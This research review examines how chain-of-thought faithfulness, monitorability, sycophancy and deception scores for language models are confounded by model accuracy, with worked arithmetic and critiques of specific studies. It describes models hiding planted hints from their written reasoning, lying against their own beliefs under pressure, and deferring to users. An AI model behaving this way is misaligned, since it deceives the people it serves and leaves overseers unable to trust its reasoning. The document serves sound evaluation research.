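Researchers can score chain-of-thought faithfulness by comparing a model's answers under different conditions, without reading its activations. Because the scores are based only on answers, they are easy to obtain but can depend heavily on the model's accuracy.

The simplest of these scores, which counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, comes from Lanham and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Over $n$ multiple-choice questions, the unfaithfulness score is

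$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i \text{ without reasoning} = \text{answer}_i \text{ with reasoning}\right]$$

They read a match as a sign that the model wrote the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway. The score predicted the results of their experiments with edited reasoning well and took less compute. They therefore used it to compare models from one Anthropic family, with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. Unfaithfulness fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose. They concluded that a model reasons faithfully about a task only if it is capable enough, but not too capable.

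### The arithmetic of agreement

Two right answers always match, so a very accurate model gets a high unfaithfulness score however it reasons. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy without reasoning and $b$ its accuracy with it. Suppose there are four options, the two answers are independent, and errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. Both answers are right with probability $ab$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and a third of the time they are then the same wrong answer. The expected score is

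$$ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}$$

| Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Expected score | Lowest and highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.32 | 0 to 0.80 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The limits in the last column hold regardless of independence or how the errors are distributed. At accuracies of 90% and 95%, the faithfulness scores of a model that relied on every word of its reasoning and a model that ignored all of it could differ by at most 0.10.

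Real answers aren't independent, if only because some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% both with and without reasoning. The formula gives 0.41. But if the model is 95% accurate on half the questions and guesses on the rest, the formula gives 0.90 for the easy half and 0.25 for the hard half, or 0.58 overall. So two models with the same accuracy can get different scores if one has more uneven knowledge.

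For models that do better than chance, the expected score always rises with accuracy. The formula can therefore explain why the large models in Lanham and colleagues' study looked unfaithful, but not why the smallest ones did.

### Letter bias and the normalised score

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a likely reason. They repeated the experiment on 15 open models from three families: Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion). The Pythia models showed the same V-shape, except that unfaithfulness began to rise at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. Many of the small models couldn't do the tasks and tended to choose the same letter each time. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with or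 without a chain of thought, so it gets the worst possible faithfulness score. It would also have perfect accuracy on TruthfulQA, because the right answer in the data they used was always "A".

To correct for this, they asked each question again without reasoning but with the options shuffled, and measured how often the model chose the same letter as before. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is question $x_i$ with its options shuffled, the normalised score is

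$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{letter}(x_i) = \text{letter}(\tilde{x}_i)\right]$$

where both letters come from answers without reasoning. After this correction the V-shape of the Pythia models became much shallower. The Llama 2 models still looked less faithful as they grew.

The correction also revealed a close relationship between the score and accuracy. A linear fit on accuracy explained 2.5% of the variance in the raw score and 74% of the variance in the normalised score. Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness.

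A result like this seems predictable from the algebra. If a model ignores the options and picks letters by habit, $U$ and $N$ are about equal and the normalised score is about 1, however strong the habit. If a model chooses by content, shuffling four options leaves its choice under the same letter a quarter of the time, so $N$ is 0.25 and the normalised score is four times the raw one, or about 3.4 at accuracies of 90% and 95%. Letter bias had raised the raw scores of the least accurate models and hidden their relationship with accuracy, and dividing by $N$ removed most of that effect.

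The 74% partly reflects differences between easy and hard benchmarks, not just differences between models, because the plot has a separate point for each model on each benchmark. Within any single benchmark, accuracy might predict the ranking of models better or worse than this figure suggests.

### Needing the reasoning and using it

A model that gets 90% of questions right without writing anything needs written reasoning less on those questions. In that sense, the correlation between faithfulness scores and accuracy is real, because ability changes what the model can do without writing, and that changes the score. This matters to anyone who plans to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

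A model may use written reasoning even when it doesn't need it. One model might settle on an answer silently and then write a justification, while another might work the answer out in writing even though it could have done so silently. Both give the same answer with and without the written reasoning, so the score can't distinguish them. Bentham and colleagues suggested that able models may store the content of the reasoning steps in their parameters, and proposed editing those parameters to see whether the answer changes.

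*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports results from a test of this kind, developed by Tutek and colleagues. The test trains the model to forget one written step at a time, then checks whether the answer it gives without reasoning changes. It works only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, which are exactly the ones that Lanham and colleagues' score counts as unfaithful. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The rates were lower for Gemma 3 4B.

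This is decent evidence that written steps can match knowledge the model uses silently, but the test behind the 50% figure is lenient. A chain of thought passes if forgetting any one step changes the answer. If forgetting a step had a 10% chance of changing the answer through general damage to the model, 47% of six-step chains would pass by accident. The test also used only questions on which a planted hint had changed the model's answer, so they aren't a fair sample.

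Lanham and colleagues' score is a reasonable measure of whether a model could answer a particular set of questions without writing out its reasoning. But using it to rank models by faithfulness mostly ranks them by accuracy.

### Human labels and wrong answers

Human judgements of faithfulness also correlate with accuracy, but in the opposite direction. Angdembay and colleagues analysed 1,303 chains of thought from four models answering questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Annotators had labelled these chains of thought for a benchmark called FaithCoT-Bench.

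| Final answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 (69%) ended in a wrong answer, which is why wrongness alone could match or beat every purpose-built metric. For a yes-or-no predictor like this, the AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers (69%) and the share of faithful chains with correct answers (71%), which is 0.70. Angdembay and colleagues measured 0.696 on the 633 chains for which all the metrics were available and 0.703 on the full set. On the full set, the prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.782 without seeing the correct answers.

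Suppose two models both write unfaithful reasoning for 14% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones. If one is wrong 40% of the time and the other 10%, their overall unfaithfulness rates will be 26% and 17%. The more accurate model looks more faithful by this measure, but the score of Lanham and colleagues would make it look less faithful. To compare the models at equal accuracy, a researcher can weight right and wrong answers the same way in both models. For example, weighting them half each gives both models a rate of about 30%.

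Angdembay and colleagues applied the same idea to detectors, scoring them separately on right and wrong answers so that a detector couldn't succeed just by identifying wrong answers. On right answers, the better metrics had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 and the judge reached 0.830. On wrong answers, none of the metrics was detectably better than guessing, although the best interval extended to about 0.60, and the judge fell to 0.679. The judge therefore detects something besides accuracy, but it performs worse on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning is.

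Two of the metrics that worked on right answers did so only when read backwards. One of them removes each reasoning step in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all steps}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all steps but } t)\right|$$

A high value on this metric is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. Among right answers, the average was 0.230 for chains that annotators called faithful and 0.405 for those they called unfaithful. With high values taken to mean faithful, the metric had an AUROC of 0.333 for these answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a justification built around a fixed answer is more easily disrupted. If they are right, ability makes faithful reasoning look unfaithful on this metric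 too.

The human labels may be biased, because the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong, and a reader who knows that an answer is wrong may be quicker to call the reasoning unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the difference between right and wrong answers persists when they use a separate yes-or-no label for faithfulness, but knowing which answers were wrong could have influenced that label too. The 69% is best read as a result for this benchmark. Their tests with planted hints avoid human labels, and the step-removal metric also ranked reasoning in the wrong direction there, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the genuine reasoning in those tests came only from questions the models could solve without a hint.

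### Tests with planted hints

Hint tests seem less affected by accuracy because they start from a known influence on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava added a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, favoring a random option that the model hadn't chosen at first, and had a judge model check whether the new reasoning mentioned it. They scored only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option, because faithful reasoning can leave out a hint that had no effect. Across three small models, three sets of questions and three types of hint, at least 80% of the scored reasoning didn't mention the hint.

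Scoring only the switches is sensible, but the score still depends on ability, because a model that is guessing will sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions. The hint changes 50 of each model's answers, and each model mentions it in 30 of those cases, or 60%. The weaker model also guesses on 400 questions and switches to the hinted option by chance on 100 of them. The stronger model guesses on 80 and switches by chance on 20. Neither mentions the hint in these cases, because it had no effect. The measured rates are then 30 out of 150, or 20%, for the weaker model and 30 out of 70, or 43%, for the stronger one.

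Angdembay and colleagues collected questions that a model first got wrong, then got right after a hint towards the right answer, without mentioning the hint. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the hint's apparent effects could have been luck. In their main test, Zaman and Srivastava removed this kind of randomness by always taking the model's most likely next word, but any added sentence can still change an answer that was nearly tied.

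Asking each question many times with and without the hint gives a better estimate of the hint's effect. But choosing the questions with the largest apparent effects also favors questions whose estimates are high by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a "cross-fit" filter in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* to make such estimates more robust to noisy questions. Cross-fitting generally means choosing questions with one part of the data and scoring them with another, so that chance results in the first part don't inflate the scores.

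Even with perfect selection, each model is scored on its own set of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, an able model may switch its answer on only 30, while a weaker one switches on 300. If both mention the hint in half of those cases, the 95% interval for that rate is roughly 32% to 68% for the able model and 44% to 56% for the weaker one. The able model also switches without mentioning the hint on only 15 questions, compared with 150 for the weaker one. The conditional rate leaves out this tenfold difference, which matters to anyone worried about hidden influence in practice.

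### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava have a more basic objection to hint tests. A chain of thought is a short summary of a very large computation, so it will leave things out, and an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. They support this with repeated sampling and a causal analysis.

For the sampling test, they generated 128 answers per question. If $n$ of them switch to the hinted option and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen switches mentions it is

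$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. It barely rose when the hint was hidden in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares marking the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rising curve indicates incomplete reporting, and that if mentions occurred at random, the curves for different hints would look more alike.

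This argument doesn't work, because random mentions at different base rates would also produce one steep curve and one flat one, much like those in the results. If a model mentions the professor in a random 13% of its answers, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries is 89%. If it mentions the black squares in 0.1% of its answers, the chance is 1.6%. The experiment does show that these models mention some kinds of hint far more often than others, but a supervisor usually reads one chain of thought, not the best of 16.

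The causal analysis is stronger. Write $p(\text{prompt}, \text{reasoning})$ for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava compared the effect of adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning with the effect of swapping in the new reasoning while leaving out the hint:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hint}, \text{old}) - p(\text{no hint}, \text{old})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{no hint}, \text{new}) - p(\text{no hint}, \text{old})$$

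Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. For the professor hint, the average indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the new reasoning didn't mention the hint. So that reasoning helped to produce the answer.

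But a dishonest justification would pass this test too. If a hint, such as a professor's opinion, leads a model to write a one-sided case for option C, that text will make the model more likely to choose C. The supervisor can see that the reasoning leads to C, but not that the hint prompted it. The causal analysis therefore refutes the claim that reasoning that omits the hint plays no part in the answer, but it doesn't show whether that reasoning is an honest account of where the answer came from.

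The judge in these experiments was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions of the hint it reported were real, and it found only 31% of real mentions. These errors nearly cancel in the overall rate. If the judge reports mentions in 20% of cases, the true rate would be about 0.20 × 0.36/0.31, or 23%. The errors matter more for claims that a particular chain of thought doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other faithfulness tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

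### Reasoning that models don't write down

If more capable models need written reasoning less, supervisors who rely on that reasoning could see less as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) examines this possibility. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify something about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The researchers used two proxies for it: how well models reason without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what their chain of thought shows.

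The researchers found that models with lower base-model perplexity, meaning they predict text better before any further training, reason better without writing. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as developers scale the models up.

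In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are strongly correlated, and urges developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity usually also differ in size, data and architecture, so the correlation may have a shared cause. Still, a direct connection is plausible, because predicting the next word of a proof or program well often requires working something out silently.

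This complicates the choice of capability control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed base-model perplexity as a measure for comparing developers' progress, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate. But adjusting a measure of unwritten reasoning for perplexity would remove from it most of what makes a new model harder to monitor. The adjusted measure would still be useful for narrower purposes, such as finding an architecture that leads to more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity predicts.

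Looped models, one such architecture, pass each word through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares the same Ouro models at different numbers of loops, which holds their parameters and training fixed. Task accuracy can still change with the number of loops, so the paper checks whether changes in monitorability between four and eight loops follow changes in the rate of successful answers. Across 32 combinations of model, task and test, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in the success rate or in the length of the reasoning. The rank correlations with length were 0.248 and 0.172. If the 32 cases were independent, the confidence interval around 0.248 would run from about -0.1 to 0.55, so length could still account for a moderate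 part of the changes.

### Holding difficulty or unaided accuracy fixed

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing tasks that a model can't do silently. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* reports a replication across eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, but when using a hint required real computation, they wrote the computation out. Emmons and colleagues had reported this "necessity effect" earlier. It gives supervisors some reason for optimism about hard tasks, but how hard a task must be before a model writes out its computation depends on the model's ability. A larger model may easily decode a hint silently that a small model has to decode in writing, so a test with the same hints isn't equally demanding for both.

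*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) tests a model only on challenging tasks that it solves. It scores whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning includes everything needed to reach the answer. Since every scored answer is right, a model can't lose points simply for making more errors. The paper treats these scores as separate from faithfulness, because written reasoning can be clear and complete without being what the model actually did. But as with filters on what a model knows, the more capable model will usually be scored on harder tasks.

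Another approach is to match models on their final performance and let the amount of written reasoning differ. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a smaller model that reasons for longer reaches about the same capability as a larger model that reasons less, and is easier to monitor. Capability can't explain this difference in monitorability, but the length of the reasoning might, since a monitor has more text to work with. That may not matter to a developer choosing which model to release, because the longer reasoning is part of what the extra computation provides.

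To compare faithfulness itself, a researcher could match models on unaided accuracy, meaning their accuracy without written reasoning. The agreement formula shows why this helps. If unaided accuracy is 25% on four-option questions, the expected score is

$$0.25\,b + \frac{0.75\,(1-b)}{3} = 0.25$$

whatever the accuracy with reasoning. On such questions, a model that improves from 50% to 95% when it writes out its reasoning no longer looks less faithful just for being right more often. The researcher would have to select the questions with one set of attempts and score them with another. Otherwise some would be questions that the model can usually answer but happened to miss: a model with a 50% chance of getting a question right will fail four times in a row about 6% of the time.

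Arithmetic makes the matching easier because researchers can adjust its difficulty. Lanham and colleagues, and later Bentham and colleagues, used sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters looked most faithful on both two-digit and three-digit sums, but with only three model sizes, the true peak could lie almost anywhere between the smallest and the largest. A researcher could instead give each model sums just long enough that it gets half of them right without written reasoning. The models would then have a similar need for written reasoning, so the comparison would show how they use it. Giving every model the same sums would show which models a supervisor can expect to reason in writing on that particular task.

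## Deception and sycophancy rates with the model's knowledge held fixed

Researchers can separate sycophancy from ignorance by counting only the questions whose answers a model knows. Suppose two models each face 100 questions, and the user suggests a wrong answer to every one. The stronger model knows 90 of the answers and the weaker one knows 40. Both adopt the user's answer on 10% of the questions whose answers they know and 60% of the rest.

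| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in on known questions | 9 of 90 | 4 of 40 |
| Adopts the user's answer on unknown questions | 6 of 10 | 36 of 60 |
| Raw sycophancy rate | 15% | 40% |
| Rate on known questions | 10% | 10% |

If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers, gives in at rate $c$ on those and adopts the user's answer at rate $u$ on the rest, its raw rate is

$$kc + (1-k)u$$

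Two models with the same $c$ and $u$ therefore differ by $(k_1-k_2)(u-c)$, which here is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, and this accounts for the whole gap. The raw rates don't show that the weaker model is more inclined to please, but they still matter to a customer who plans to ask such questions, because that model will endorse far more wrong answers.

In practice, researchers have to infer what a model knows from its answers. If the questions have four options, the weaker model will guess right on about 15 of the 60 it doesn't know, and the stronger model on 2 or 3 of the 10 it doesn't know. A researcher who keeps every question that a model first answers correctly will then measure rates of 24% and 11%, so lucky guesses bring back much of the gap.

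### Screening out lucky answers

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* applies a stricter screen to 2,476 exam questions in science, medicine and engineering. The model first has to answer the question correctly. It then sees six altered versions. Three swap the letter of the right option with that of a wrong option and leave the texts in place, and the other three swap the texts and leave the letters in place. In all six, the model has to prefer the letter that now belongs to the right text. A model that guessed independently each time would pass with a probability of 1/4 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 256. In the example above, the weaker model would keep about 0.2 lucky guesses instead of 15, and its measured rate would be 10.3%.

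In practice, a model's guesses on different versions of a question aren't independent. A model that leans slightly towards the text of the right answer will pass every version. The screen therefore removes correct answers that come from luck or a preference for certain answer letters, but keeps those that come from weakly held knowledge.

After the screen, the researchers state each of the three wrong options as the user's opinion and count a question as flipped if any of them changes the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 32.8%. The average rate for a single opinion could be anywhere from 10.9%, if only one opinion changed the answer to each flipped question, to 32.8%, if all three did. The reported rate therefore isn't comparable with one from a test that makes a single suggestion.

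Models still differ widely when compared only on questions they know. When the user expressed doubt without naming another answer, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral 7B on 10.7% and Gemma 2 9B on 0.8%. These models are similar in size, so differences in training probably matter, though Llama may also have been less confident in its answers.

### Right and wrong first answers

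A model that changes its answer after a user's suggestion can be correcting a mistake, so Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, separated cases by whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's suggestion was right. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 short-answer factual questions. The rates below are averages over models and topics.

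| First answer | User's suggestion | Change counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right to wrong | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | Right to wrong | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong to right | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong to right | 9.6% |

A single flip rate would combine the first and third rows, so a model that made more mistakes at first would look more sycophantic because it had more chances to accept a good correction. The second row is a check on the first. Deference can't explain why a model drops a right answer that the user has just endorsed, so these changes probably reflect general instability, and some of the 19.5% may too.

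Keeping only questions that a model first got right did not remove the link with accuracy. Across the 14 models, accuracy correlated at -0.73 with the rate in the first row (95% interval about -0.91 to -0.33). The 2024 survey of chat models found the opposite on its own sycophancy test, where more capable models tended to resist the user less (correlation -0.668). Accuracy's correlation with the rate in the second row was even stronger, at -0.80. Weaker models are less stable even when the user agrees with them, so instability probably accounts for part of the -0.73. Subtracting each model's second rate from its first would roughly correct for this.

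Larger models gave up right answers less often, but they were no better at finding the right answer when their first answer and the user's suggestion were both wrong. Seo and colleagues would have missed this if they had used only a single flip rate.

### Lies against an elicited belief

To measure deception, a researcher has to establish what a model believes, whether or not the belief is true. The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, does this with 1,500 items. Each item pairs a proposition, such as a value for the US poverty rate in 2020, with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The prompt might ask for a press statement that would read better with a lower figure.

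The researchers record what the model states under pressure. Separately, they ask it about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. A model that consistently answers 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 4% in the press statement has lied, while one that consistently answers 4% and writes 4% is inaccurate but honest.

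If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no belief to contradict, so it can't lie on that item. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies among all items, so unstable beliefs raise the score.

The procedure seems to detect real contradictions. The automatic verdict matched the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth, its answers matched the verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. But they kept only prompts that had drawn a dishonest response from an AI, so the rates don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use.

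Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and -0.599 with honesty. Even if the models were independent, the interval around the honesty correlation would be wide, from about -0.80 to -0.28. The result doesn't support the idea that larger models become more honest as they learn more, but the way the score treats unstable beliefs could have produced some of the negative correlation. Two of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B (13.1%) and Qwen 2.5 0.5B (15.4%), had the lowest lying rates in the full results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest on more items than any other model, but it lied on 26.6%.

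The Qwen 2.5 models make a cleaner comparison because they come from one family. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates and cover only items on which the model made an explicit statement that was either honest or a lie.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Accuracy | Lies, all items | Lies, explicit statements | Same, over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.8% | 15.4% | 49% | 87% |
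| 1.5B | 28.8% | 26.9% | 51% | 85% |
| 3B | 46.8% | 33.8% | 52% | 74% |
| 7B | 51.6% | 39.0% | 57% | 75% |
| 14B | 64.4% | 47.7% | 64% | 78% |
| 32B | 63.7% | 43.9% | 60% | 75% |
| 72B | 66.0% | 49.2% | 68% | 80% |

The raw lying rate more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the rate among explicit statements rises only from 49% to 68%. The trend disappears in the ten-run version, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. Similarly, when Ren and colleagues dropped items on which a model held no belief, the negative correlation between compute and honesty across their panel weakened on the single-run score and vanished on the ten-run score.

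They take the weaker ten-run trend to mean that larger models, when honest, are more consistently honest. Noise could also explain the trend. A model that accidentally contradicts its belief in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, and small models are presumably more erratic. Accidental contradictions may also affect the single-run figures. On a yes-or-no proposition, a model whose statements were unrelated to its beliefs would contradict them half the time, so the smallest model's 49% may include little deliberate lying. If so, the fourth column understates how much deliberate lying grows with size.

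With beliefs held fixed, larger models lied at least as often as smaller ones on a single attempt, but the size of the increase depends on how much of the small models' inconsistency is accidental. A researcher could estimate the accidental share by repeating the neutral questions as often as the pressure prompt and comparing the two rates of contradiction.

### Deception without pressure

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, reported the opposite trend with size. They gave 16 models logic puzzles with no incentive to deceive. For example, if Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice, can Lucy contact Alice? She can't, because nothing connects Brandon to Anna. The model then gets an easier question that involves fewer links but the same gap, such as whether Brenda can contact Anna. The researchers treat its answer to this question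 as its belief. Their deceptive behaviour score is the probability that the model gets the first question wrong and the easier one right, averaged with the result for a reversed wording.

Among open-weight models, this score fell as model size increased ($R^2$ = 0.336, a correlation of about -0.58). A second score, for deceptive intention, also fell ($R^2$ = 0.360, a correlation of about -0.60). The paper lists only eight open-weight models, so the interval around -0.58 runs from about -0.91 to 0.21, and there may be no relationship.

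The definition of deception could by itself reverse the sign of the correlation with size. On MASK, a weak model often has no stable belief to contradict, so it lies less. In the puzzles, a weak model fails long questions that a strong one solves, and each failure counts as deceptive if the model gets the short question right. Consider a model that never tries to deceive and simply guesses whenever a chain is too long for it:

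| What the model can solve | Deceptive behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Neither question | 0.25 |
| Only the short question | 0.50 |
| Both questions | 0 |

The score first rises with ability and then falls to zero. Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern in the weaker models, whose scores rose as the chains grew longer and then dropped on the longest chains, where the models resorted to guessing.

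They acknowledge that the behaviour score can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability, and they also require a high intention score. That score compares accuracy on complete chains with accuracy on broken ones, on the theory that a hidden goal would favour one kind. But a shortcut would too. Suppose a model that loses track of a long chain assumes 80% of the time that the chain is complete. It will be right on 80% of complete chains and 20% of broken ones, for an intention score of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If it can solve the short questions, its behaviour score will be 0.80. The reversed wording cancels out a preference for the word "yes" but not the assumption that chains are complete.

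One of Wu and colleagues' own experiments supports this reading. They told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the models a reason to invent one. The intention scores moved in that direction, but the behaviour scores barely changed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the behaviour scores depend mainly on the length of the chain. One would expect this if those scores measured difficulty.

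Three OpenAI models took both tests. On MASK, o3-mini lied on 48.6% of items, GPT-4o mini on 45.3% and GPT-4o on 44.5%. On puzzles with ten people, their behaviour scores were 0.00, 0.47 and 0.28. The model that lied most on MASK, by a small margin, thus had the lowest score on the puzzles, which were probably just easy for a model trained to reason. (MASK ran it at low reasoning effort.)

The difference in definition is therefore enough to explain the opposite signs, although the studies also use different models, measure size differently and differ in whether they apply pressure. A fairer puzzle test would use only chains that a model reliably solves, then add an incentive to answer falsely.

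### Changes of mind that exceed the evidence

Counting only known questions excludes cases where a model is unsure and deferring to the user may be sensible. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and treats the user's disagreement as evidence that halves the odds. The probability falls to 0.38, so the model switches. A model that started at 0.95 and gave the user's view the same weight would fall only to 0.90 and keep its answer. Judged by flip rate, the first model would appear sycophantic and the second firm, even though the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, fell by 0.69 for both.

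Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use log-odds to test whether a model gives a user's opinion more weight than the same opinion from someone else. They ask the model for a probability with no opinion given, then with the opinion attributed to a named third party, and then with it attributed to the user. The first shift accounts for the opinion's value as evidence. They treat any further shift when the opinion is the user's as sycophancy. The method doesn't require known correct answers, so they could apply it to moral judgements, cultural norms and forecasts of how a conversation will end.

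| Model | Total shift in log-odds | From no opinion to third party's | From third party's to user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | -0.04 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | -0.08 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o mini shifted more than Phi-4 in total, but most of its shift also occurred when a third party held the opinion, so Phi-4 is the more sycophantic of the two by the last column. The sizes of these shifts aren't very stable. When Atwell and colleagues asked for each probability five times instead of once, the part of the shift attributable to the user fell from 1.16 to 0.35 for Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still had the smallest values, so the small models' extra deference to users doesn't seem to be only a rational response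 to uncertainty. Six models are too few to establish a trend with capability.

A second test checks a model's final probability against its own other estimates. The model states how likely a claim $X$ is, and how likely some piece of evidence $E$ would be if the claim were true or false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should assign after seeing the evidence:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

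Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.50, then receives evidence that it rates 0.6 likely if the claim is true and 0.3 likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the model should raise its probability for the claim to 0.67. If it reports 0.75 instead, and then 0.85 after the user endorses the claim, its error grows from 0.08 to 0.18. If it stays at 0.50 after the evidence and moves to 0.65 because the user endorsed the claim, its error falls from 0.17 to 0.02. Atwell and colleagues describe this second case as being right for the wrong reason.

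They report that deference increased error in models that had already updated too far. This follows from the definitions, since raising a probability that is already too high increases its error. Over all cases, the change in error ranged from -0.032 to 0.059, so the average effect on consistency was small and varied in direction.

The second test also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, because $E$ doesn't include it. The comparison with a third party is a better test of whether the model changes its answer more than rational updating justifies, but it assumes that the user knows no more than a named stranger. That may be wrong when the question is about the user's own conversation.

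In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) apply a similar idea to ordinary replies, without asking for probabilities. For each of 349 propositions, they wrote 32 prompts from users who range from sceptical to convinced, and excluded prompts that contained new evidence. Two language models estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the proposition. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply's log-odds on the prompt's, fitted separately for each proposition and then averaged. Fitting each proposition separately removes differences in models' initial beliefs about it, so the score measures only how far the reply moves with the user.

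On conversational prompts, GLM-5.2 scored 28 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1. If a user's confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 90%, a model that scores 28 and starts at 50% would move to about 65%, and one that scores 1 would barely move. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, GLM-5.2's score rose to 70 and Claude Fable 5's rose to 19. A model's score depends heavily on the kind of request, even when the propositions are the same.

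### Own questions and shared questions

Researchers who compare models only on questions the models can answer correctly have to choose between two designs. In an own-item design, they score each model on all the questions it can answer. In a shared-item design, they use only the questions that every model can answer.

Models' own items differ in difficulty, which affects flip rates. Seo and colleagues found that, among science and technology questions that models first got right, a wrong suggestion flipped the answers to 10.9% of the easiest and 47.2% of the hardest. Suppose two models each give in on 10% of the easy questions they know and 45% of the hard ones. The weaker model knows 50 easy and 5 hard questions, and the stronger one knows 60 easy and 30 hard. Their own-item rates are 13% and 22%, so the stronger model looks more sycophantic only because a larger share of the questions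 it knows are hard. If it knows everything the weaker model knows, the shared items are the weaker model's 55 questions, and both models give in on 13% of them.

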